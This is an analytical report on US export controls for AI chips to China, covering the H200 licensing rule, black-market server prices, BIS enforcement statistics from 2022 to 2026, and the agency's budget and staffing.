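Officials hoped that selling the H200 would slow China's efforts to replace American chips, while the newer Blackwell generation stayed out of reach, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. A BIS rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of 15,824 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900. Nvidia's B200 exceeds both limits.

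The exporter also has to meet several conditions:

- Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau cannot exceed 50 percent of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- The sales must not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips meant for American users.
- An independent laboratory must test each shipment in the United States, though it may test only a sample of the chips.
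- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users who are in China, Russia or six other places, or whose parent companies are.

BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips sent to China from third countries and for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. An H200 made in Taiwan therefore has to pass through the United States, where the government collects a separate 25 percent tariff. Taxing the chips on import avoids the constitutional ban on export taxes that had made the H20 deal doubtful. The tariff on a chip valued at its reported price of about $27,000 would be about $6,750.

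The laboratory test can reveal that a seller has understated a chip's performance, but not where the chip goes after delivery. BIS relies mostly on the buyer's own screening for that, and it needs staff to check the screening.

### Why few chips arrived

Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s by the end of 2025, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock, according to Reuters figures in ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*. Nvidia planned to ship the first 40,000 to 80,000 by mid-February, as Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) reports.

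BIS approved 879,868 chips from December 2025 to May 2026, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to export. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee published records of these approvals in November, and that they mark several of the largest orders as "not shipped". Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that Alibaba got approval for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it wanted. More than 30 percent of the approved chips were for four companies that the Pentagon now links to the Chinese military, although only Tencent was on its list when BIS made the decisions.

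Beijing was the main obstacle to H200 sales. Chinese officials told customs officers to block the chips at the border, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. By May, ten Chinese companies had American permission to buy, but Nvidia had delivered nothing, and the buyers were holding back on Beijing's advice. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* adds that Chinese officials reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities because the chips had to pass through the United States. That route let Washington collect its tariff. As with the H20, Beijing also wanted companies to buy Chinese chips.

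China loosened the block slightly in July. Officials told large technology companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, and should prefer Chinese chips for inference. By early November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

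Nvidia's accounts suggest a similar scale. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that the company sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October. At $27,000 each, that is about 89,000 chips. Sales in the previous quarter were less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, so the two quarters together probably total no more than 130,000 chips. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped these shipments. Kress gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

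CNA's two sources also said that 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. At $27,000 each, those chips would be worth $16 billion, nearly seven times the quarter's reported sales. Nvidia may still have owned most of them, which would explain the gap, or the sources may have been wrong. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so Nvidia would have needed licences to send the chips there. BIS had approved slightly fewer than 580,000 Nvidia chips by May, according to The Insider's Russian-language summary of Washington Post reporting.

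### What a smuggled server cost

Reporters have tracked the price of the B300 server, which holds eight of Nvidia's fastest Blackwell chips. The table applies the earlier break-even formula to the reported prices, again assuming that the fine equals the legal purchase price and that handling costs 10 percent of it.

| Date | Price in China | US price | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan (about $570,000) | $500,000 | 2 percent |
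| April 2026 | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | $550,000 | 26 percent |
| June 2026 | More than 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | $550,000 | 30 percent |
| Late September 2026 | $2 million | $550,000 | 55 percent |
| Late November 2026 | $3 million to $3.4 million | $550,000 | 67 to 71 percent |

The first two rows come from Reuters' reporting in The Standard, the third from the Financial Times and the last two from sellers interviewed by the Washington Post. Expecting to lose one server in 20 would have kept a smuggler out of the trade in late 2025, but a year later a smuggler could have lost two in three and still broken even.

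The late-2025 figure is the least certain, because a small premium makes the result very sensitive to the US price. Thubron notes that the Financial Times put that price at only about $400,000. At that price, the break-even risk would rise to 13 percent in late 2025 and 44 percent in June 2026. The formula also assumes that handling costs stayed the same. If the crackdown raised them to 60 percent of the purchase price by June, because smugglers had to use longer routes and pay more people, the break-even risk that month would have been 13 percent instead of 30.

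Prices of older chips rose too. Servers with A100s, which Nvidia launched in 2020, went from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000 by June, according to the Financial Times figures in Tom's Hardware. In late September, the price-reporting agency Shanghai Metals Market listed A100 servers at 1.15 to 1.35 million yuan in *Indexes Edge Up for Two Cards; H200 Rental at 98,000*. The price may not have doubled over the summer, though, because the Financial Times's traders may have meant servers whose A100s have 40 gigabytes of memory. Shanghai Metals Market's servers had the 80-gigabyte version, which rents for about three times as much.

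One of CNA's sources said an H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan by the end of October, about three times its price a year earlier. When Nvidia set its licensed price in December 2025, an eight-chip H200 module was due to cost about 1.5 million yuan, roughly 15 percent below the grey-market price.

Nearly all these figures are asking prices from a handful of unnamed traders. Reuters had four sources in April, and a single person supplied both of its October prices. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* reported that traders were advertising B300 servers in November in videos on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, but people in the business warned that many sellers could be middlemen or scammers. Shanghai Metals Market collects far more quotes, but it could not confirm a sale behind any of the high-end quotes in its *A100 monthly rental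 prices catch up on October 9* (2026), which ranged from 14.1 to 18 million yuan and did not specify the model.

Two documents support the general price level. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that a university's procurement result of 21 October lists two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, close to Shanghai Metals Market's September quotes of 425,000 to 428,000 yuan. *#B300 新聞*, a page from the Taiwanese news site 鉅亨網, reports that the AI company Moonshot rented 32 B300 servers in August, which a filing with Beijing regulators valued at 350 percent above the US price. That would be about $2.5 million per server, in line with what sellers were asking in early autumn.

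### Rents rose less than purchase prices

By June, rents for AI chips in China matched or exceeded those in the United States, according to a Financial Times survey. In 2024, small Chinese providers had been cheaper. The rent for a B300 server had reached 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract in April.

Rents for older chips rose less. An H100 server in the Shanghai region cost 82,500 yuan a month in late September, 10 percent more than the 75,000 yuan reported during the glut of early 2025. The purchase price had risen far more. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 complete machine 3.4 million, 5090 hundred units 455,000* lists an H100 server at 3.4 million yuan in September, against roughly 2.2 million in 2024, though the agency cautions that the September figure is a single quote. A buyer renting out the server would have needed 41 months to recover the price, compared with 29 months in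 early 2025.

H200 rents were rising faster by late September, when a customer in Guangdong signed a three-year lease on 64 servers at 135,000 yuan per server per month, about 15 percent above the usual range, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *5090 annual rental 14,800; H200 three-year closed-end 135,000*. A completed deal is better evidence than a quoted price.

Yicai Global's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index* (2026) reports that the agency's composite index stood at 16.535 yuan per chip-hour on 20 November. That is about 95,000 yuan a month for eight chips. The index can't be compared directly with the September rent for an H100 because it converts several kinds of chip into H100 equivalents.

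### What pushed prices up

Traders gave Reuters and the Financial Times several explanations: the smuggling crackdown, strong demand from Chinese technology companies, the customs freeze on H200s, and higher hardware prices everywhere.

Worldwide price rises explain little of the increase in China. If the Chinese price of a B300 server had risen by 10 percent, as the US price did, it would have gone up by 400,000 yuan by April, but it went up by 3 million. Computer memory had become expensive, and it accounted for most of a 195,000-yuan difference between two quotes for a server with gaming chips. But two terabytes of memory for a high-end AI server would cost around 450,000 yuan at September prices, about 3 percent of what sellers in Shenzhen were asking for the whole machine. In November, rental contract prices for B300s fell by 10 percent, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, while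 sellers in Shenzhen were asking record prices.

Demand from Chinese companies grew. The AI developers MiniMax and Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen team reported up to six or seven times as much use of their models in February and March as in December, according to a Morgan Stanley note cited in The Standard. The increase in A100 prices could have come from either higher demand or a smaller supply of smuggled chips. Many A100s entered China legally before the ban, and their owners can resell them without getting them past American or Chinese customs, so higher smuggling costs could not have raised their price directly. But buyers who could no longer find or afford a B300 would also have bid for A100s.

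Rents are better evidence of why buyers paid more. If companies simply needed more computing power, they would have bid up rents along with purchase prices. In the limited H100 data, purchase prices rose about five times as much as rents in percentage terms, which suggests buyers paid extra because they expected hardware to become harder to get.

The timing suggests that the crackdown contributed to the spring price increase. Chinese ports had been checking for all banned chips since the autumn of 2025, yet a B300 server still cost only about 4 million yuan at the end of that year. The price rose sharply after US prosecutors charged Supermicro's co-founder in March. Taiwan and Malaysia then opened their own investigations, which restricted the routes traders had used. Reuters' sources also blamed uncertainty about the H200, which left buyers without the legal alternative they had expected.

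Prices in Hong Kong give a rough idea of where the extra cost arose. In late September, Shanghai Metals Market listed "high-end" servers at $1.1 million to $1.55 million for delivery in Hong Kong and at 13.9 to 16.88 million yuan, or about $2.1 million to $2.5 million, in Shenzhen. If these were B300s, the price doubled or nearly tripled between the United States and Hong Kong, then rose by another 60 to 90 percent between Hong Kong and Shenzhen. Chinese customs therefore probably contributed to the scarcity, but most of it arose before the servers reached the mainland border.

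Single H200 cards cost $53,500 in Hong Kong and 420,000 yuan in Shenzhen, or about $55,500 excluding China's 13 percent sales tax. The difference may be small because a single card, unlike a server, fits in a suitcase and is easy to carry across the border.

The cause of the autumn price increase is less clear. The US remote-access rule of 16 November and Nvidia's request that its manufacturing partners stop shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries both restricted supply, and one trader expected stocks in China to run out within two or three months. But Reuters' source said Blackwell servers already cost more than 20 million yuan (about $3 million) by the end of October, before the rule. Traders may have expected tighter controls, or demand may have kept growing.

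None of this shows how many chips got through. In October, one seller was offering 128 high-end servers for immediate delivery in Shenzhen, which would hold more than 1,000 chips worth about $340 million. If that offer was genuine, smugglers could still move large batches seven months after the Supermicro charges. A Shenzhen trader told the Washington Post that tighter supply raises prices, but demand becomes very low beyond a certain point. Demand at those prices may therefore be quite elastic, in which case a further crackdown would cut smugglers' revenue as well as their sales.

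### A forecast that relied on the H200

In one forecast from early 2026, China would acquire computing power equal to about 320,000 B300 chips during the year, with a 90 percent range of 150,000 to 600,000. Legal H200s would make up about 60 percent of that and Huawei's Ascend chips about 25 percent. The remaining 15 percent would be smuggled chips and Ascends that foreign factories had made illegally.

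Based on 16-bit speeds, the H200 share comes to around 440,000 chips. At most about 130,000 had been sold by late October and shipments have since stopped, so the year's total will probably be less than a third of that share. The forecaster had good reason to expect more, since Washington had approved the sales, Nvidia had chips in stock and customers had ordered millions, but underestimated Beijing's willingness to leave Chinese companies short of chips.

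The forecaster expected smuggled chips and illegally made Ascends together to contribute the equivalent of about 110,000 H100s. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling alone in 2025 is more than four times that. The forecaster may have started from a lower estimate of past smuggling, but the 2026 total could come close to the forecast only if other sources, legal or illegal, made up for most of the missing H200s.

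### Do licensed sales reduce smuggling?

Licensed H200 sales could reduce smuggling because a licensed chip was expected to cost less than a smuggled one and would come with Nvidia's support and no legal risk. Few companies would turn to the black market for a chip they could order from the manufacturer. The grey market quietened in July 2025, when Nvidia expected H20 licences. Reuters' sources also said that uncertainty about H200s pushed up the price of B300s in 2026. If so, at least some buyers see the two chips as substitutes.

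Opponents can point out that a B300 has more than twice the H200's arithmetic speed, so a company training a large model would still want the faster chip, just as Tom's Hardware found buyers still seeking B200s after the H20 announcement. Approved buyers can also resell licensed chips. A buyer who paid 1.5 million yuan for eight H200s in early 2026 could have sold a server containing them for about 6 million yuan in October, and BIS would have had to detect the resale from abroad.

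BIS approved nearly 880,000 chips, each at least as fast as an H100. Epoch AI's median estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China in 2025 is equivalent to 480,000 H100s. Even if the approved chips had all arrived and ended smuggling completely, China would have gained much more computing power than it lost. Licensing on that scale therefore can't be justified as a way to reduce China's supply, though it could make sense as a way to keep Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia, which was the administration's main argument, or because officials prefer sales they can see.

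The events of 2026 don't show whether licences reduce smuggling, because so few licensed chips were delivered. The black-market price of an H200 server kept rising through the autumn while Nvidia was shipping about 89,000 licensed chips, but customers had ordered millions. The RTX Pro 5500, a weaker graphics card that complies with the US rules, may provide a better test. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of these cards, worth more than $35 billion at list price. If the cards arrive and the price of smuggled servers used for inference falls while the price of those used for training does not, legal supply will be the most likely reason.

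## What the enforcement statistics show, 2022 to 2026

Traders blamed part of the 2026 price rise on an enforcement crackdown, and the Trump administration also says there has been one. Its main evidence is an 18-fold rise in penalties, from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Most of that rise came from a few very large cases, none of which involved smuggled AI chips. Enforcement involving AI chips is hard to identify in the published statistics because BIS combines its work on all controlled goods, from aircraft parts to handguns.

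### Four years of figures

The table uses US government fiscal years (fiscal 2025 ran from October 2024 to September 2025) for everything except indictments, which are counted by calendar year. The figures for fiscal 2022, 2023 and 2025 come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY 2022 Annual Report*, *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023* and *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. The fiscal 2024 figures, many of them rounded, come from the bureau's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025). A dash marks a missing figure.

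| | Fiscal 2022 | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-use checks | 1,151 | 1,509 | over 1,440 | 1,840 |
| Of which before shipment | 84 | 54 | – | 54 |
| Countries checked | 54 | 62 | 60 | 73 |
| Convictions | 58 | 67 | – | 65 |
| Prison time (months) | 1,509 | 1,779 | – | 2,668 |
| Administrative actions | 69 | 147 | nearly 70 | 53 |
| Civil penalties | $1.9 million | $303.4 million | over $6.5 million | $108.1 million |
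| Criminal fines | $0.5 million | $1.7 million | nearly $5 million | $84.0 million |
| Forfeitures | $1.6 million | $3.4 million | nearly $3 million | $81.5 million |
| Restitution | $8.3 million | $9.0 million | over $15 million | $5.3 million |
| Warning letters | 517 | 515 | – | 455 |
| Detentions | 658 | 634 | over 700 | 705 |
| Seizures | 93 | 185 | over 2,600 | 232 |
| Indictments (calendar year) | – | – | 112 | 162 |

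The seizure count for fiscal 2024 doesn't fit the rest of the series. BIS may have counted individual items that year, or the figure may be a typo, with an extra zero added to 260.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 60 percent more end-use checks in fiscal 2025 than three years earlier. Officers stationed abroad account for all of the growth, with about 740 checks in fiscal 2022 and 1,620 in fiscal 2025. Part of the early increase came from checks in China, all of which Beijing had blocked for more than two years. *BIS Export Enforcement Year Review 2022* describes the policy that ended this. If a government keeps stalling, BIS puts the company first on its Unverified List, a public warning that it could not confirm who the company is, and then on the Entity List. BIS completed more than 130 checks in China in the year after the policy change, according to Export Compliance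 Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). That is over a third of the increase between fiscal 2022 and 2023.

Convictions rose from 36 in fiscal 2020 to 50 in fiscal 2021, according to *Export Enforcement Measures See Big Jump* by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. They reached 67 in fiscal 2023 and then levelled off, with 65 in fiscal 2025.

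BIS calls its enforcement "far stronger" in 2025 than in 2024, and indictments rose by 45 percent. Compared with fiscal 2023, checks in 2025 were up 22 percent, detentions 11 percent and prison time by half, but warning letters were down 12 percent, and civil penalties and administrative actions each fell by almost two thirds. The Biden administration had advertised fiscal 2023 as a record year for convictions and checks, so 2024 was the easier baseline for its successor.

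### The 18-fold rise in penalties

The claim is based on calendar years, and the rounded totals actually give a 20-fold rise. In fiscal years, the same four kinds of payment (civil penalties, criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution) rose a little over ninefold, from about $30 million in 2024 to $279 million in 2025. But the total for fiscal 2023 was $318 million, so payments fell between fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2025.

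One case dominates civil penalties in nearly every year.

| | Civil penalties | Largest case | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 | $303.4 million | Seagate, $300 million | $3.4 million |
| Fiscal 2024 | $6.5 million | TE Connectivity, $5.8 million | $0.7 million |
| Fiscal 2025 | $108.1 million | Cadence, $95.3 million | $12.8 million |
| January to mid-July 2026 | about $293 million | Applied Materials, $252 million | about $41 million |

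The 2026 total is the sum of five publicly announced settlements, so it may be slightly too low. It fits the testimony of the head of BIS, Kessler (2026), who told Congress on 14 July in *FY27 BIS Budget* that administrative penalties had already doubled from 2025.

Seagate kept selling its hard disk drives to Huawei by the million after its two main competitors had stopped. Cadence, which makes chip design software, supplied software and equipment worth $45.3 million to China's National University of Defense Technology, which was using an alias. The case against Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking machines, concerned sales to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker.

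According to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks, BIS told Applied Materials in September 2020 that it needed a licence for certain sales to SMIC. Applied feared that waiting for one could put $1 billion of business a year at risk. It began assembling some machines partly in the United States and finishing them in South Korea, mistakenly believing that this took them outside US export law. The shipments were worth about $126 million, and BIS imposed the legal maximum penalty of twice that value. The penalty came more than five years after the warning and reflects investigators' work over much of that time.

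Most of the remaining $41 million for 2026 is a $36.2 million penalty on Bosch over sensors of a kind found in phones and cars. Bosch reported the violations itself, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

Criminal payments are just as concentrated in a few cases. Cadence also received a criminal fine of $78.5 million in fiscal 2025. (BIS suspended half of the civil penalty until Cadence paid the criminal one, so adding the two may overstate what Cadence owed.) A court ordered John Walker to forfeit $70.2 million in a case over helicopter parts sent to the Philippines. That case had 80 counts, 68 of them for employing mechanics without certificates. Without these two cases, the criminal total for fiscal 2025 is about $30 million, the same as the year before.

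BIS chose to demand the maximum penalty from Applied Materials, and a lawyer interviewed by Kharon thought it did so partly because big companies largely ignore small fines. Large penalties give a compliance officer at Nvidia or Dell reason to take notice. But such penalties work on companies with billions in revenue and a reputation to protect, and much of the chip trade runs through shell companies that have neither.

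### How much of this concerned AI chips

For penalties and convictions in fiscal 2025, the answer is almost certainly none. BIS lists 63 of its 65 convictions by name, and courts had sealed the other two. None of the 63 involved AI chips, while 28 involved guns, gun parts or ammunition. The 53 administrative actions break down as follows:

- 29 orders barring people from exporting after a criminal conviction, most of them for smuggling guns or ammunition;
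- 13 temporary denial orders, nearly all over Russian airlines or other aircraft;
- 10 civil penalties, with a median of about $1.1 million;
- one suspended ban on a company that had undervalued its exports.

Timing explains some of this. Hsu's guilty plea in Operation Gatekeeper, for example, came ten days after the fiscal year ended. BIS also lists convictions by sentencing date, which adds months to an already slow process.

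The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Export Enforcement* reviews for 2023 and 2024 list no cases of AI chip smuggling. The closest case in 2024 was the arrest of a man accused of stealing AI trade secrets from Google. In calendar 2025, prosecutors announced cases against ten defendants over smuggled AI chips. If BIS included all ten among its 162 indictments, they made up 6 percent of the total and a fifth of the increase. The rise from none to ten is a real change in how hard the US government pursued this trade, but it is not visible in the overall figures.

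BIS does not break down its end-use checks, warning letters or detentions by product, but the total value of detained goods gives a rough upper limit on how many AI chips it detained. In fiscal 2024, BIS detained goods worth about $313 million. If all of them had been AI servers at $300,000 each, BIS would have detained about 8,300 chips, or 5 percent of the number that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China that year. The true share must have been far lower, since BIS also detained many other goods and eventually releases some of what it detains.

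### Inspections and the growth of computing power

End-use checks rose by up to 28 percent between fiscal 2024 and 2025, while new AI computing capacity has been growing roughly 2.5-fold a year. Dividing checks by new capacity gives an index of how well inspections kept pace. The index is set at 100 for fiscal 2022 and assumes that both grew at these rates every year.

| Fiscal year | End-use checks | New computing capacity | Checks relative to capacity |
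|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2023 | 131 | 250 | 52 |
| 2024 | 125 | 625 | 20 |
| 2025 | 160 | 1,563 | 10 |

The index fell by about half in the last year and by 90 percent over three years. Slower growth in capacity would have made the fall smaller, but even if capacity had grown only 1.5-fold a year, the index would have dropped by about half since 2022.

This is only a rough guide to enforcement intensity, mainly because the checks cover all controlled goods. Suppose AI chips made up 2 percent of checks in fiscal 2024 and 10 percent in fiscal 2025. The number of AI checks would have risen from 29 to 184, more than sixfold, and inspections would have outpaced capacity. BIS may have shifted its checks toward AI chips after server smuggling received wide press coverage, but it has published nothing to confirm this.

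Capacity is also an imperfect measure of the inspectors' workload. Much of it never leaves the United States. One visit to a data centre with 20,000 chips covers as many chips as 500 visits to resellers with 40 each, so the number of foreign buyers matters more than the number of chips. And because newer chips are faster, capacity grows more quickly than the number of servers officers have to find.

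It would be better to compare the number of checks with the amount of smuggling, but no one can measure smuggling well. If Epoch AI's uncertain median estimates are right, checks per smuggled chip fell by about a quarter between 2024 and 2025, and checks per unit of smuggled computing power fell by more than half.

A Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) official said in a December 2024 speech that there were more than 32 million exports of goods with both civilian and military uses in 2021. At its 2022 pace, BIS would have made one check for every 28,000 of those exports.

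### Deterrence, and two readings of the record

Kessler argues that before 2025 many companies treated export controls as a cost of doing business, and that heavy penalties have changed this. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick adds that fines would cover the cost of new agents, as reported in Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Peters (2026), who runs enforcement at BIS, makes the same case in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, comparing the $278 million collected or imposed in fiscal 2025 with a budget of $87 million. The year before, these payments covered only about a third of the budget, and two cases account for the difference. An agency that must show a profit also has a reason to pursue rich manufacturers with poor paperwork rather than smugglers who can't pay.

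Officials' testimony weakens the claim that deterrence has returned. Peters told Congress that violators exploit the agency's small numbers "by increasing their diversion activities", and that the maximum penalties are too low to deter them, noting that the fixed maximum is about $374,000 per violation, compared with $1.2 million for arms exports. For an AI server, the alternative limit of twice the transaction's value usually matters more. In the earlier model, doubling the fine to that limit would lower the break-even risk at November 2026 prices only from 67 to 58 percent.

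Critics doubt that the counts reflect good work. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) found weaknesses in how BIS chose shipments to check, how it recorded and rated the results, and whether it followed up on violations. BIS accepted four of the audit's six recommendations. The audit covered Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023, not AI chips, but if the same weaknesses affect checks in Malaysia, 1,840 visits could be less useful than 1,000 well-chosen ones.

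Senator Maria Cantwell's complaint about Megaspeed is that BIS could have put the company on the Entity List and did not, which a table of actions cannot show.

End-use checks, detentions and warning letters are the best published measures of effort, since they depend mostly on how many people BIS has and where it sends them. Administrative actions are less reliable. In fiscal 2025, BIS signed 19 of its 29 post-conviction bans on a single day, and since 2022 it has resolved some less serious cases without a fine, which lowers the number of penalties but not the amount of work. Indictments reflect effort from a year or two earlier.

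Penalties, forfeitures and total prison time mainly reflect the size of the cases that happen to finish in a given year. In fiscal 2025, Walker's sentence of nearly 34 years made up 15 percent of total prison time. Seizures depend partly on luck, such as whether a tip arrives before the cargo leaves.

None of these figures measures deterrence, the smuggling that people decided not to attempt. The price gap between the United States and Hong Kong is a closer measure because it includes what smugglers charge for their risk before Chinese customs officers are involved. But the gap also rises with demand, so analysts need a measure of quantity as well.

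BIS could estimate the rate of diversion by choosing some of its checks at random. At present, it aims to visit buyers it considers risky. A quarter of checks in fiscal 2022 and 2023 led to follow-up action, but that includes visits inspectors could not complete, so it isn't a rate of diversion. If officers visited 100 randomly chosen foreign buyers of AI servers each year and found chips missing at 10 one year and 5 the next, the improvement could easily be chance. With 400 visits a year, a fall from 10 to 5 percent would probably be real, and 400 is less than a quarter of the checks BIS already makes.

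## Budgets, staff and the choice of what to inspect

BIS can't visit every foreign buyer of AI servers, so a smuggler's risk of being caught depends heavily on how many people BIS has and where it sends them. Its budget roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, and its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. But GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) found that 104 of the 182 new positions were for a separate office that protects American technology supply chains, for example by keeping Chinese and Russian software out of cars. The licensing division gained one position, while the number of applications it processed rose by 53 percent in ten years. Enforcement grew from 171 positions to 247.

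GAO also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan. BIS had drawn one up in 2016 to guide its budgets until fiscal 2022, but its budget requests stopped mentioning the plan after fiscal 2017. BIS gave GAO a staffing assessment from March 2024, but not the model used to produce the numbers. Officials said that volatile budgets discouraged them from forecasting beyond the next request. Their reluctance is understandable, but without longer forecasts Congress has little basis for judging how many people BIS needs. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger", which taken literally would mean at least 30,000 people.

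### What Congress has paid for

| | All of BIS | Enforcement budget | Enforcement positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024, enacted | $191 million | $86 million | 247 |
| Fiscal 2026, requested | $303 million | $192 million | 473 |
| Fiscal 2026, enacted | $235 million | $122 million | 299 |
| Fiscal 2027, requested | $450 million | $301 million | 669 |
| Fiscal 2027, Senate committee draft | $414 million | – | – |

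The first two rows come from the Bureau of Industry and Security budget request for fiscal 2026. House appropriators proposed the full $303 million, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025). Congress settled on $235 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. Enforcement got 52 more positions than in 2024, instead of the 226 it requested.

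The money also came late. The fiscal year began with a 43-day government shutdown, and President Trump did not sign the increase into law until 23 January 2026 (Barnes Richardson, 2026). BIS then had about eight months of the fiscal year left to recruit.

For fiscal 2027, BIS wants 370 more enforcement positions: 290 agents, 23 support specialists and 57 people to generate leads and prosecute cases. It also wants to raise the number of officers abroad from 25 to 65. These 40 additional officers are probably among the 290 agents, since the three groups already account for all 370 positions. Mondaq puts the enforcement share of the request at $255 million rather than Kessler's $301 million, perhaps because the two sources count shared overheads differently.

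Congress was still working on the 2027 budget six weeks into the fiscal year. The Senate Appropriations Committee's 12 November draft, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), would give BIS 8 percent less than it requested.

Kessler's figures are for funded positions, so they don't show how many people BIS has hired. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked how many employees had left BIS since January 2025 and how many it had replaced. She wrote that the Commerce Department as a whole had lost about 20 percent of its staff, but gave no figure for BIS. At the end of fiscal 2024, 9 percent of BIS positions were vacant. If the same share of the 299 enforcement positions were vacant now, about 270 would be filled.

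### Five days a year for each case

The average BIS agent was handling 26 cases and 19 leads in 2025, according to the agency's budget request. With about 230 working days in a year, that allows about five days for each case or lead. An investigation on the scale of the Supermicro case takes far longer, so an agent who works on one has to neglect many of the others. BIS, which was asking for money at the time, said this caseload was far above that of comparable agencies but did not name them.

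The government generally has five years to act on a violation, and the earliest shipments of controlled AI chips will start to pass that limit in October 2027. Mondaq reports that Peters has supported extending it to ten years.

Few officers work in the region that smugglers use most. A single export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, including Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, according to both Lawfare and Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*. BIS has since expanded its overseas staff, but Kessler did not say how many of the 25 are posted there.

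The old computer systems that Senate investigators criticised in 2024 also slow the agency down. GAO found that officials at the departments that help review licences could not easily see BIS's background reports on foreign buyers, which are on a separate classified site. Energy Department officials did not always know that a report existed. Some reviewers had recommended denying an application only to get the missing information through the dispute process. In May 2026 BIS's databases were still "antiquated", according to a letter in *Senator Banks Urges BIS to Modernize Technology to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

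### Licence delays

Warren's letter says that BIS took an average of 62 days to process a licence application in 2025, up from 38 days in 2023. The agency processed 30,500 applications in fiscal 2025, about 20 percent fewer than its average for 2019 to 2023. The letter also cites reports that BIS was holding some routine applications indefinitely, although it is supposed to resolve them or refer them to the president within 90 days.

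BIS can average 62 days per completed application and still hold others indefinitely. If it decides 80 applications in an average of 62 days and leaves another 20 unanswered for a year, the average for completed applications is still 62 days. The number of applications waiting, and how long they have waited, would be more informative. Warren asked for the number of applications received as well as the number processed.

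The cause is also in dispute. Warren suggests BIS has too few staff and cites reports that Kessler was holding up applications to review large numbers of documents. Kessler says officials used to rubber-stamp licences, which implies that some of the delay is deliberate. The shutdown can't explain the fall in applications processed, because it began the day after fiscal 2025 ended.

Longer waits for licences could make enforcement harder. Since November 2026 more buyers in Southeast Asia have needed licences, and an honest company that waits months for a decision may turn to a reseller who already has servers. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* finds nothing in the 2027 budget request about clearing the backlog. The request does include 38 engineers to help decide what needs a licence and to testify in criminal cases.

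### Why licensed sales also need checking

A licence lets BIS know who is buying the goods and what they have promised, but the buyer can still break the promise. Grunewald cites reports that Chinese companies legally bought chipmaking machines for older kinds of chip and then used them to make advanced ones. A company with a licence for H200s could likewise resell them or rent them to someone it did not declare.

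Grunewald estimates that inspectors need about 70 visits a month to monitor every million AI chips. BIS approved nearly 880,000 chips for China in the six months to May 2026. If all of them had arrived, monitoring them at that rate would have taken about 740 visits a year, equal to 40 percent of the end-use checks BIS made on all goods worldwide in fiscal 2025. Most of those visits would have been in China, where BIS needs the government's cooperation.

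Inspectors also need clear licence conditions to check against. Defense Department officials told GAO about seven licences from which BIS had removed conditions after the reviewing agencies agreed on them. BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five, and said those conditions either repeated the exporter's own assurances or did not apply to the sale. Its explanation may be right in each case, but the department learned of the removals only when it looked up the old licences as precedents.

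### Where the effort goes

BIS says little in public about how it divides its staff. Peters told Congress that it concentrates on areas "likely to maximize deterrence", which could justify almost any choice. Its completed cases are better evidence, though they reflect decisions made a year or more earlier.

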